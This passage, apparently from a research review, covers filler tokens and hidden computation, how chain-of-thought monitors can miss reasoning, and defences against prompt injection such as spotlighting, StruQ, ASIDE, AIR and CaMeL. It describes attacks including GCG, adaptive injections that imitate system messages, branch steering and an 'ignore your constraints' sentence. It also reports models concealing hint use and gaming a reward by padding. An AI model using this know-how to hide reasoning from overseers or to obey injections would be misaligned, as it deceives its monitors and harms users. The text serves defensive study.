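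The best filler depended on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. Counting was the best filler for Opus 4.5 on multiplication but did nothing for Qwen3-235B when the prompt included ten examples. For Qwen3-235B, the fillers that did the most harm without examples gave the largest gains with five or ten. Qwen3.5-397B's score on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. Filler can therefore change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to extra computation.

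One experiment suggests that some gains from filler tokens may not come from computation on the problem at those tokens. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before it, including the question. On multiplication without solved examples, accuracy was 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with the blocked filler. Nearly the whole gain remained, although the model could not have worked on the problem at the blocked filler tokens. The filler may have helped by drawing attention away from other tokens, as an attention sink does, or by changing the distance between the question and the answer.

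This limits what a gain in accuracy can prove, but it doesn't overturn Brauer and colleagues' findings. Their swaps showed that the dots in DeepSeek V3 held information about the specific question and that the model used it. Both effects could occur in the same model. Blocking attention from the dots to the question in DeepSeek V3 would show how much of its 30-point gain on equations depends on computation at the dots.

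Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler helped Opus 4.5 follow a simple hidden rule about its answers without making its multiplication less accurate.

#### Attempts to train the ability

The team then tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler. They first fine-tuned it on filler and answers from Opus 4.5. Its accuracy rose, but by the same amount with and without filler. They suggest that imitation fails because the useful computation happens in Opus 4.5's internal vectors, which a list of numbers doesn't record.

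Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, did no better. During training, Qwen3-235B came to use certain fillers more than others and improved at multiplication, but afterward it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without on 10,000 problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pfau and colleagues had also found it hard to teach models to use filler, so it is unclear why some frontier models acquired the ability from ordinary training.

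### From filler to ordinary delimiters

None of these studies tested whether a model uses the few structural tokens in a normal chat prompt as extra room for computation. The experiments show that a model could do this, but there are several reasons to doubt that it makes much difference.

Templates add very few tokens after the question. The weather example has three, while most of the filler experiments used between ten and several hundred. Greenblatt notes that the prompts without filler already had a few filler-like tokens. The measured gains therefore came on top of anything those tokens contributed. Baherwani and colleagues also found that the benefit in Qwen3-235B was spread over the whole filler. When they copied vectors from a helpful filler into a less helpful one, copying a single position had no meaningful effect, but copying all positions in an early layer recovered over 90%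 of the difference.

Even a short filler can hold a useful value. With only a count from 1 to 5 as filler, Brauer and colleagues found the recalled fact among the two strongest numbers in 86% of correct one-fact cases. Without any filler, they found the sum of two facts at the answer position, but the two numbers were weaker there and not clearly separated. A model with few extra tokens may therefore do the same computation at a single position.

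In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) provide the closest evidence on delimiters. They inserted between 16 and 8,192 spaces, line breaks, tabs, full stops, dashes or padding tokens just before the word "Answer" in multiple-choice and mathematics questions. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained up to 12.4 points. It did best with full stops on one multiple-choice test and with line breaks on the other. Larger models gained less, and with more than 1,024 added tokens accuracy almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, which is about chance on four-option questions.

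One of these results involves a reserved token, Llama-3.1-8B's end-of-text token, which the researchers used because the model has no separate padding token. It worked better for Llama than any other filler, and 256 copies still left accuracy well above the baseline. In the other models, more than 64 padding tokens severely harmed accuracy. The Llama result shows that a structural token can serve as filler, at least in large numbers.

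The study by Jang and colleagues is weaker evidence of hidden computation than the work on DeepSeek V3. Its largest gains come from the best of many combinations of token and length, so some of them are probably due to chance. The researchers also relied on attention maps to see what the added tokens did, and did not swap the tokens' contents between questions.

The same swap could test whether the structural tokens in chat templates help a model compute its answers. Researchers could give a model two-fact questions without filler, copy the keys and values of END and START from one question to another, and check whether the answer changes. They could then add more copies of a marker and see whether accuracy rises. Until someone does this, there is no good evidence that the few structural tokens in a chat prompt noticeably increase what a model can work out.

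Structural tokens may also be the wrong place to look for hidden computation. Pfau and colleagues point out that any easily produced text can act as filler, such as a repetition of the user's question. A model's polite opening sentence gives hidden computation many more token positions than the markers around it do.

### What a monitor can and cannot see

Many developers monitor models by reading their chains of thought or having another model read them. This works only to the extent that the text reflects the computation behind the answer. Filler is an extreme case because the text is the same whatever the model computes. Ordinary written reasoning can mislead too. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints in the prompt and found that, in some settings, the models mentioned the hints in less than 20% of the cases where they used them.

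The depth limit is the best reason to keep monitoring the text a model writes. A plan with many dependent steps won't fit in one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results, where a monitor may be able to catch the plan. Consistent with this, Scott Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to evade monitors without substantial help when a task requires written reasoning. But the limit rises as models learn to do more in one pass. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of tasks that models can complete without writing any reasoning. It treats the result as a lower bound, partly because a model might encode reasoning in innocent-looking text, but it does not claim that current models are hiding anything.

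Baherwani and colleagues tried to produce such encoding by training Qwen3-235B to answer two questions in one reply. They rewarded the model for putting its work on the second question into its reasoning about the first, or penalised it when a monitor found that work there. The model never hid useful information in the first passage. Instead, it earned the reward in easier ways, such as padding the passage with more reasoning about the first question. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment covered only one model and a few reward schemes.

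Developers could also remove the need for readable text on purpose. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, train a model to reason in special tokens that have no meaning in any human language, so its reasoning is shorter and takes less compute. Unlike the dots in a fixed row, each of these tokens is chosen by the model, and the choice goes back in at the first layer, so a sequence of them can carry intermediate results forward. The depth limit that applies to a fixed row of dots would then no longer protect a monitor that reads only text.

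Reading a model's internal states can recover some of what the text leaves out. The logit lens takes little compute, and on the tasks Brauer and colleagues chose, it often showed both the hidden values and the step that failed. Baherwani and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer to the variable-counting task from Qwen3-235B's vectors at the filler. The best classifier was right 70% of the time with a helpful filler, compared with 57% without filler and 20% by chance.

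Such monitoring requires access to the model's vectors, so usually only the developer of a closed model can do it. It also works best when the hidden content is a number or a name. A goal or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token, and the logit lens misses information that the model stores in directions unrelated to its vocabulary. Brauer and colleagues tested models that had no reason to conceal anything, so it is unknown whether the method would work on a model trained to hide its computation from such monitoring.

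## Marking the source of text inside the model

When an application builds a prompt, it can tell which words came from the developer, the user or a web page. The chat template reduces this information to a few role markers, and models often infer roles from other cues, such as the style of a passage. Several research teams have tried to give the model a clearer signal, and their designs differ mainly in how easily an attacker can imitate it. Attackers can imitate a symbol in the prompt because it is text. A source label is a tag that the application supplies alongside the text, so nothing written on a web page can change it.

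### Marks in the prompt

The simplest designs need no access to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for an application to alter an untrusted document before it enters the prompt. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

- **Delimiting** puts a special symbol before and after the document.
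- **Datamarking** replaces every space with a special character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- **Encoding** rewrites the document in a code such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

The Microsoft team tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, it followed more than half of these instructions. Delimiting cut the rate by about half, datamarking lowered it to 3.1%, and encoding to zero. Datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less accurate, but GPT-4 performed well with it on most tasks.

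Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can write the closing symbol into the document. With datamarking, an attack written without spaces would receive no marks. They therefore recommend inserting the marks at random places and choosing a new marker for every request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, an attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing it, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30.

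A secret marker prevents forgery, but the model can still obey an instruction that carries the mark. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines a version that inserts a token after every eight characters of an email. It attributes most of the benefit to the insertions breaking up the tokenization of injected phrases, which makes the model less likely to react to them. If so, spotlighting works mostly by garbling the attack and less by showing the model whose text it is reading. An attacker could then look for wording that still works when broken up.

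### Training a model to respect the marks

Spotlighting depends on a model following an explanation it has never practised. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, add the practice. Their system accepts the developer's prompt and the outside data as two separate inputs. A front end joins them with reserved delimiters and deletes any delimiters that it finds in the data. (The source-aware encoder blocks typed reserved tokens without deleting anything.)

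The team then trains a base model on ordinary instruction examples, some of which have an extra instruction in the data that the correct answer does not follow. After this training, fewer than 2% of hand-written attacks succeeded on Llama and Mistral models, with little or no loss of answer quality.

Automated attacks succeeded more often against StruQ. In one, a language model writes and refines the injections. StruQ reduced this attack's success rate on Llama from 97% to 9%. Another, GCG, repeatedly swaps tokens to make the attacker's desired reply more likely. It chooses the swaps using the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the output. StruQ reduced GCG's success rate only from 97% to 58%.

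Two later methods build on this approach. The instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, extends it from two levels of authority to several, ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. SecAlign keeps StruQ's two levels but trains on pairs of responses to the same poisoned prompt, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second, so the model learns which response to avoid as well as which to imitate. Meta SecAlign, a general-purpose model released in 2025, comes from the same line of work.

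### Shortcuts that models learn instead of roles

These methods put injected commands only in the untrusted part of the prompt, in both training and testing. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could therefore score well by learning to ignore phrases typical of attacks, without learning anything about roles.

The researchers checked this with a version of GPT-3.5 they had trained on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt set a limit, such as a ban on specific investment advice, and the user asked for something beyond it. They added a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints, either to the user's message or to the system prompt. A model that distinguishes between roles should follow that sentence only when it appears in the system prompt.

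| Model | Refusals with the sentence in the user's message (%) | Refusals with the sentence in the system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 74 |
| After training | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Training made the model less sensitive to roles. It had apparently learned to distrust the sentence wherever it appeared. The test used only 50 samples and one model, which was not OpenAI's own. Still, it shows that a defence can score almost perfectly on standard tests without separating roles.

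Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that the model had no attacks to memorise. In each example, the user's text could be read as either data or an instruction. In one, the system prompt asks the model to say whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothesis, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The model should classify the question and not answer it. The researchers then tested the model on attacks against systems that guard a password.

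The model did much better than before, but partly by associating roles with types of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. It treated a request to check grammar, for instance, as an instruction no matter who made it. Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected much of this:

| Attack set | Original model: attacks resisted (%) | After training (%) | With swapped examples (%) |
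|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10 | 90 | 94 |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0 | 86 | 94 |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 |

The improved model still relied on another shortcut, which was to give authority to whatever text came nearest the beginning. When a general remark such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the main instruction in the system prompt, accuracy on one attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting the remark after the main instruction lowered accuracy much less. Inserting empty tokens at the start, or changing only the numbers that encode each token's position, also weakened the instruction. Ye and colleagues found a similar effect of position with their role probes.

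Wang and colleagues suspect that attention sinks contribute to this. Pretraining makes models very good at recognising the first tokens of a text but gives them little practice with role markers. More varied training examples also reduced reliance on this shortcut, though the team expects other shortcuts to replace it.

They therefore strengthened a signal that always separates the roles. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. They gave it position k + 1 + d instead, leaving the order within each part unchanged. With k = 8 and d = 512, the user's text starts at position 521. The application sets these numbers, so nothing an attacker writes can close the gap.

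With the initial training data, the gap raised Llama's resistance to TensorTrust extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, and Gemma's from 70% to 92%. Training the delimiters' embeddings raised these rates only to 35% and 75%. The gap had a smaller effect on hijacking attacks, and Llama's resistance to one Gandalf set fell from 90% to 85%. On ordinary password checks, Llama's accuracy fell by one or two points. The gap also weakened the start-of-text shortcut in both models. These tests had a single boundary between two roles, whereas an agent's prompt may have dozens.

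### Marks in the embedding

Hines and colleagues proposed a separate channel for control information, like the one that telephone companies adopted, but saw no straightforward way to build it into current language models. A partial version labels every token with its source. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which Tong Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this by adding a learned vector for the source to each token's embedding. The word "send" then enters the network as a different vector in a user's request than in an email.

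Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed rotation for the same purpose. Instruction tokens keep their normal embeddings. For data tokens, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The pair (3, 1), for example, becomes (−1, 3). Its length is still √10, and the dot product of the two versions is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so they are at right angles. This holds for every pair, and therefore for the whole embedding. Because all data tokens rotate the same way, the distances and angles between them don't change, and the model can keep using what it has learned about which words are similar. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to work with it.

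The team trained six base models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples without attacks. The standard models in the comparison had delimiters and a prompt that explained them. To measure separation, the researchers placed an unrelated instruction, called a probe, in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt:

separation = (probes followed in the instructions but not in the data) / (probes followed in the instructions)

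If a model follows 80 of 100 probes in the instructions, and ignores 60 of those 80 when they are in the data, its score is 75%. The table shows four of the six models:

| Model | Standard (%) | ISE (%) | ASIDE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 |

ASIDE raised the score on all six by 12.3 to 44.1 points. The largest gain, on Mistral 7B, is the least convincing, because that model also followed fewer of the probes placed in its instructions (25.3%, down from 45.0%). Zverev and colleagues attribute this drop to a brittle measure, since Mistral's score on a general test of answer quality rose slightly. Llama 3.1 8B also followed fewer of these probes (63.0%, down from 70.3%), while Qwen3 followed more.

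ASIDE also made the models more resistant to injection. Averaged over the six models, attack success fell as follows:

| Test | Standard (%) | ASIDE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ attacks after the data | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ attacks before and after the data | 45 | 36 |

On four sets of direct attacks, ASIDE lowered the average success rate by 9.4, 8.6, 2.7 and about zero percentage points, while ISE did about as well as the standard models. Results varied widely between models. On the last set, the rate for Qwen3 fell from 45.3% to 7.6%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. These rates are too high for ASIDE to be a defence on its own. But the training contained no attacks, so the models can't have improved by memorising typical attack phrases, as the GPT-3.5 model in Wang and colleagues' test apparently did.

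Another experiment confirmed that the model uses the rotation. When the researchers used normal embeddings instead of rotated ones for a probe instruction in the data, and changed nothing else, the model obeyed the instruction nearly twice as often.

A network could learn to undo the rotation in its first few layers. To check, the team compared the rotated model's vectors at the last token with those of the standard model. In Llama 3.1 8B, their cosine similarity rose from about zero to 0.8 at layer 8, then fell to about 0.7. With ISE, the similarity passed 0.9 at layer 9. A simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the start in both designs, but in later layers ISE lost most of its advantage over the standard model. ISE's learned offset apparently fades as later layers add to it, which may explain why ISE had so little effect here.

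Rotation might also weaken forged markers. If someone types a reserved token into a document, the application labels it as data, like the rest of the document, so its vector is at right angles to the genuine marker's. But in Zhan and colleagues' swap experiment, some other vectors worked almost as well as the real one, so this protection would need to be tested separately.

### Labels at every layer

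If a label fades, the model can receive it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add a label vector to each token before every layer and once more after the last:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[kᵢ]

Here xᵢⱼ is the vector of token i as it enters layer j, kᵢ is the token's privilege level, and Sⱼ is layer j's table of learned vectors. The three privilege levels, from highest to lowest, are instructions, data, and the model's own response. For Llama-3.1-8B, the tables add 33 × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 parameters, or about 0.005% of the model's size.

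Kariyappa and Suh compared the method, called AIR, with delimiters and ISE. They trained each version on poisoned examples in two ways: on correct answers only, as in StruQ, and on pairs of answers, as in SecAlign. Every combination stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks. The table shows how often GCG, which searched for a 100-token prefix, made the models print a given word:

| Model | Training | Delimiters (%) | ISE (%) | AIR (%) |
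|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | correct answers | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | pairs | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | correct answers | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | pairs | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | correct answers | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

AIR had the lowest rate in every row. Kariyappa and Suh report that its rate was 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than the next best method's, although the figures in the last row give only 1.4. ISE did worse than delimiters on the smallest model, so labelling every token doesn't always work better than marking the boundaries.

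Answer quality generally fell only slightly. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B trained on correct answers, which lost 4.2% on a general test. With that training, AIR also made the two larger models follow fewer legitimate instructions on the separation test. Training on pairs gave a better balance.

The original GCG attack used 500 steps, but the gradient attack here used only 50 against models trained on correct answers and 200 against the others. Its success was still improving with more steps, so a longer attack would probably do better than the table shows.

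### Labels in the attention score

AIR supplies the label repeatedly but leaves the model to learn what to do with it. In September 2026, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, proposed a design that also limits which tokens can influence which others. Their Provenance-Aware Transformers use four source labels:

| Label | Source |
|---|---|
| 0 | the operator's system prompt |
| 1 | the model's own output |
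| 2 | the user, and other content that the application permits |
| 3 | untrusted external content |

The model adds a vector for the label to each token's embedding, multiplied by a learned scale that helps it survive the rescaling in the first layer. The main change is in attention. When position i attends to position j, the score becomes

score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + b(rᵢ, rⱼ)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two labels. There are 16 values of b, which all layers and heads share. The researchers start b(1, 3) and b(2, 3) at a large negative number and the other values at zero, then train them all.

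Suppose a position in the reply gives equal scores to a word from the user and a word from a web page, so each has a weight of 0.5. A bias of −5 divides the second word's exponential by about 148, and its weight falls to 0.007. User tokens need the same restriction, because a question that comes after the web page could otherwise carry the injected instruction into the reply.

Training has two stages. The first uses about 105,000 ordinary examples to get the model used to the labels, and the second uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain injections. The next table compares the finished Llama-3-8B model with one trained on the same data without labels. The first three tests use fixed attacks from datasets outside the training data. In the last two, the attacker had full access to the model and ran an automated search for 2,000 steps.

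| Test | Undefended (%) | Training only (%) | Training with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-Attack | 21.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| DataSentinel | 24.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 50.7 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Neural Exec | 48.4 | 19.7 | 1.6 |

Zhang and colleagues also give 0.9% for the last result. Training alone accounts for most of the protection against GCG, but the labels help greatly against Neural Exec. The protection depends on the attention bias. When the researchers set this bias to zero in the trained model, fixed attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, far more often than on the undefended model.

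To measure any loss in quality, a language model compared the answers with those of the original model, with 50% meaning equal quality. Llama-3-8B scored 48.8% with the labels and 58.1% after the same training without them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.9% with labels and 60.7% without, and Mistral-7B scored 42.7% and 28.0%. The labels therefore made Llama's answers worse and Mistral's better.

The way Zhang and colleagues labelled their data seriously weakens these results. In the injection examples they built for the second stage, only the injected instruction has label 3, while the document around it has label 2. The labels therefore mark exactly where the attack is for the model, and an application that could locate the attack this precisely could delete it. In practice, an application can identify a web page as untrusted but not which sentence is malicious, so it would have to give the whole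 page label 3, and the assistant could then hardly read the page.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate content with label 3 just as strongly as an injection. Their quality test uses only general requests, so it doesn't measure this loss. An assistant that summarises a stranger's email has to attend to the email without obeying it, and the study doesn't show that the design allows this. Zhang and colleagues suggest finer labels, or weaker suppression combined with a detector. The detector would have to judge text by its content, which the labels were meant to make unnecessary.

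### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of attacks, although a real attacker would study the defence and change tactics. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each defence and had large computing budgets. Their automated attacks proposed an injection, observed the result, scored it and revised the wording. One version used reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the injections, and another used a language model to vary the most promising injections. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition.

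The adaptive attacks exceeded 90% success against most of the defences, including three that mark the source of text:

| Defence | Fixed attacks (%) | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1 | above 95% |
| StruQ | below 2 (hand-written attacks) | every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 2 | 96% |

Many of the successful attacks on the trained defences imitated system messages. This fits both Wang and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to recognise particular attacks and the finding that models can treat a passage as coming from a particular role because it sounds like that role.

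The result may not apply to every version of spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues describe the version they tested as using delimiter tokens, the method Hines and colleagues advise against, so the result is weaker evidence about encoding or about datamarking with a secret marker. The study also measured whether a determined attacker could succeed, not how much effort the attack would take. A defence that fails this test may still stop people who copy known attacks.

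The 12 defences don't include the position gap, ISE, ASIDE or AIR, and Provenance-Aware Transformers came later. The studies that introduced the position gap and ASIDE tested them only against fixed attacks. ISE and AIR were tested against the short gradient search, and Provenance-Aware Transformers against longer ones on a single model. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching for readable text instead. On a subset of the tests, the human competitors together succeeded in every scenario, compared with 69% for the automated search.

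The low attack success rates for AIR and Provenance-Aware Transformers are therefore provisional. An attacker can't change the label on an email, but can try thousands of plausible messages until the model acts on one despite its label. Until someone tests both methods against this kind of attack, it is unclear whether labels inside the network resist injection better than marks in the prompt.

### When a correct label is not enough

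All these designs depend on the application to label the text, which is easy when an email program fetches a message. It is harder when a user pastes a stranger's email into a chat, because all the text then comes from the user. Zverev and colleagues limit ASIDE to applications that know in advance which text is data, and leave general-purpose chat for later work.

A label records where a token came from, but the token's vector may later contain information from other sources. Under ASIDE or AIR, a template marker that follows a document keeps its instruction label even as attention adds information from the document to its vector. The experiments on refusal showed that such markers can strongly influence a reply. Provenance-Aware Transformers could have the same problem if an application gave these markers the system label. Their design starts b(0, 3) at zero because the system prompt comes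 before any untrusted text, but a marker placed after a document could attend to that document.

The assistant's own writing is harder to label. If an agent summarizes a web page for use in a later step and an injected instruction survives in the summary, the instruction no longer carries the web page's label. In Provenance-Aware Transformers it gets label 1, and the initial bias doesn't stop later positions from attending to it. AIR gives the model's response the lowest privilege, which is safer, but its tests covered only single exchanges. They don't show whether the model would refuse a command it had copied into its own notes.

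An application could label everything the assistant writes with the trust level of the least trusted text it has read. But after the assistant read one web page, its plans and notes would all count as untrusted, and a model that ignored instructions in them could not carry out a long task. CaMeL controls the flow of instructions and data from outside the model, so it doesn't rely on the model to tell trusted text from untrusted text.

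## Limiting what untrusted text can cause outside the model

Training makes a model less likely to obey an injection, but an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Some designers therefore assume that some injections will succeed, and use ordinary software to limit their effects.

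### The two-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller runs the tools and passes values between the models. A request to summarise the latest email goes as follows:

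1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name VAR1.
2. The controller does so, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

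If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model processes it, and that model has no tools to carry it out. A forged role marker might make the quarantined model treat the instruction as the user's, but it wouldn't give the model any tools. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can check the answer completely, for example against a fixed list of categories.

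Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The user might also paste a stranger's text into a request, or follow advice that an attacker has slipped into a summary.

### How CaMeL checks a tool call

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out another flaw and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model can plan this safely, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. An instruction hidden there can make it return the attacker's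 address instead, and the controller then sends the document to the attacker.

In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified version for this request might be:

```
notes   = find_file("notes of last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title   = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
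file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Since the quarantined model took the address from the notes, the address counts as untrusted if the notes do. The interpreter checks these tags against a policy before each tool call. Unlike source labels inside a model, the tags don't depend on how the model processes them.

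Suppose the policy lets the assistant email the user's approved contacts, including Bob, and requires the user's consent for any other address. The table shows what several injections in the notes could do:

| Injection in the notes | Two-model pattern | CaMeL with this policy |
|---|---|---|
| An order to forward the inbox | Nothing, because the plan has no such step | Nothing, for the same reason |
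| A stranger's address in place of Bob's | The stranger gets the document | The interpreter asks the user first |
| Another contact's address in place of Bob's | The other contact gets the document | The other contact gets the document |
| The name of a confidential file | Bob gets the confidential file | Bob gets it, unless the policy also checks who may read the file |

The interpreter can't detect whether an address is false. If Bob were not an approved contact, it would request the user's approval even when the notes were accurate. Someone therefore has to write and maintain good policies, and users who get too many requests may start approving everything. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

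CaMeL also doesn't try to stop injections that only change text, such as one that makes a summary misleading. Its developers demonstrated two side channels through which it can leak information indirectly. For example, if a program loads a web page only when a private file contains a certain word, the page's owner can learn whether the word is there.

### The cost in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

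An independent test found a much larger loss. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used a language model to write injections and revise them over six rounds, knowing only how often each one worked. They also tested Progent, which lets an agent plan as it goes but checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and the success of the adaptive attack:

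| Model | Tasks, no defence (%) | Tasks, Progent (%) | Tasks, CaMeL (%) | Attacks, no defence (%) | Attacks, Progent (%) | Attacks, CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7 | 63.2 | 26.3 | 52.4 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2 | 73.7 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 57.9 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5 | 78.9 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
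| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agents' task completion rates fell by 25 to 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely obeyed these injections even without CaMeL, so it gained little protection in exchange for a large drop in completed tasks. The drop may be larger than with o3 because smaller models are worse at writing a complete program in advance. Ma and colleagues also left out AgentDojo's workspace tasks, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

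Some tasks can't be planned in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent learns what to do along the way, for example when a checkout page tells it to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of them without a defence. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any, so the fact that no attack succeeded either means little. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so its results are weak evidence of how CaMeL handles open-ended work.

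In other tasks, the user wants outside text to determine what the agent does. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions precisely. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o mini in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, and in 43.3% where the request specified everything. Software can't simply block the text from causing actions, because the user asked for that. Current systems ask the user to approve the action, and Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for such defences.

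### Agents that use a screen

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before each step, which exposes its planner to whatever the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead had the planner write branches in advance for everything it might meet, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A quarantined model examines the screen, and a fixed check decides which branch to follow. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

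This design protects control flow (which steps can run and under what conditions) but not data flow (the values that fill in those steps and decide between branches). In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The quarantined model reported the notice's position, and the agent followed a legitimate branch of its plan and clicked through to the attacker's website. Policies are hard to apply to clicks because a click, unlike an email, has no recipient to check, and its meaning depends on what is on the screen.

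*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that limits the websites and tools available in each branch. The system asks the user for any security-critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to get closer to this:

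| Pattern | How it works | What an injection may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
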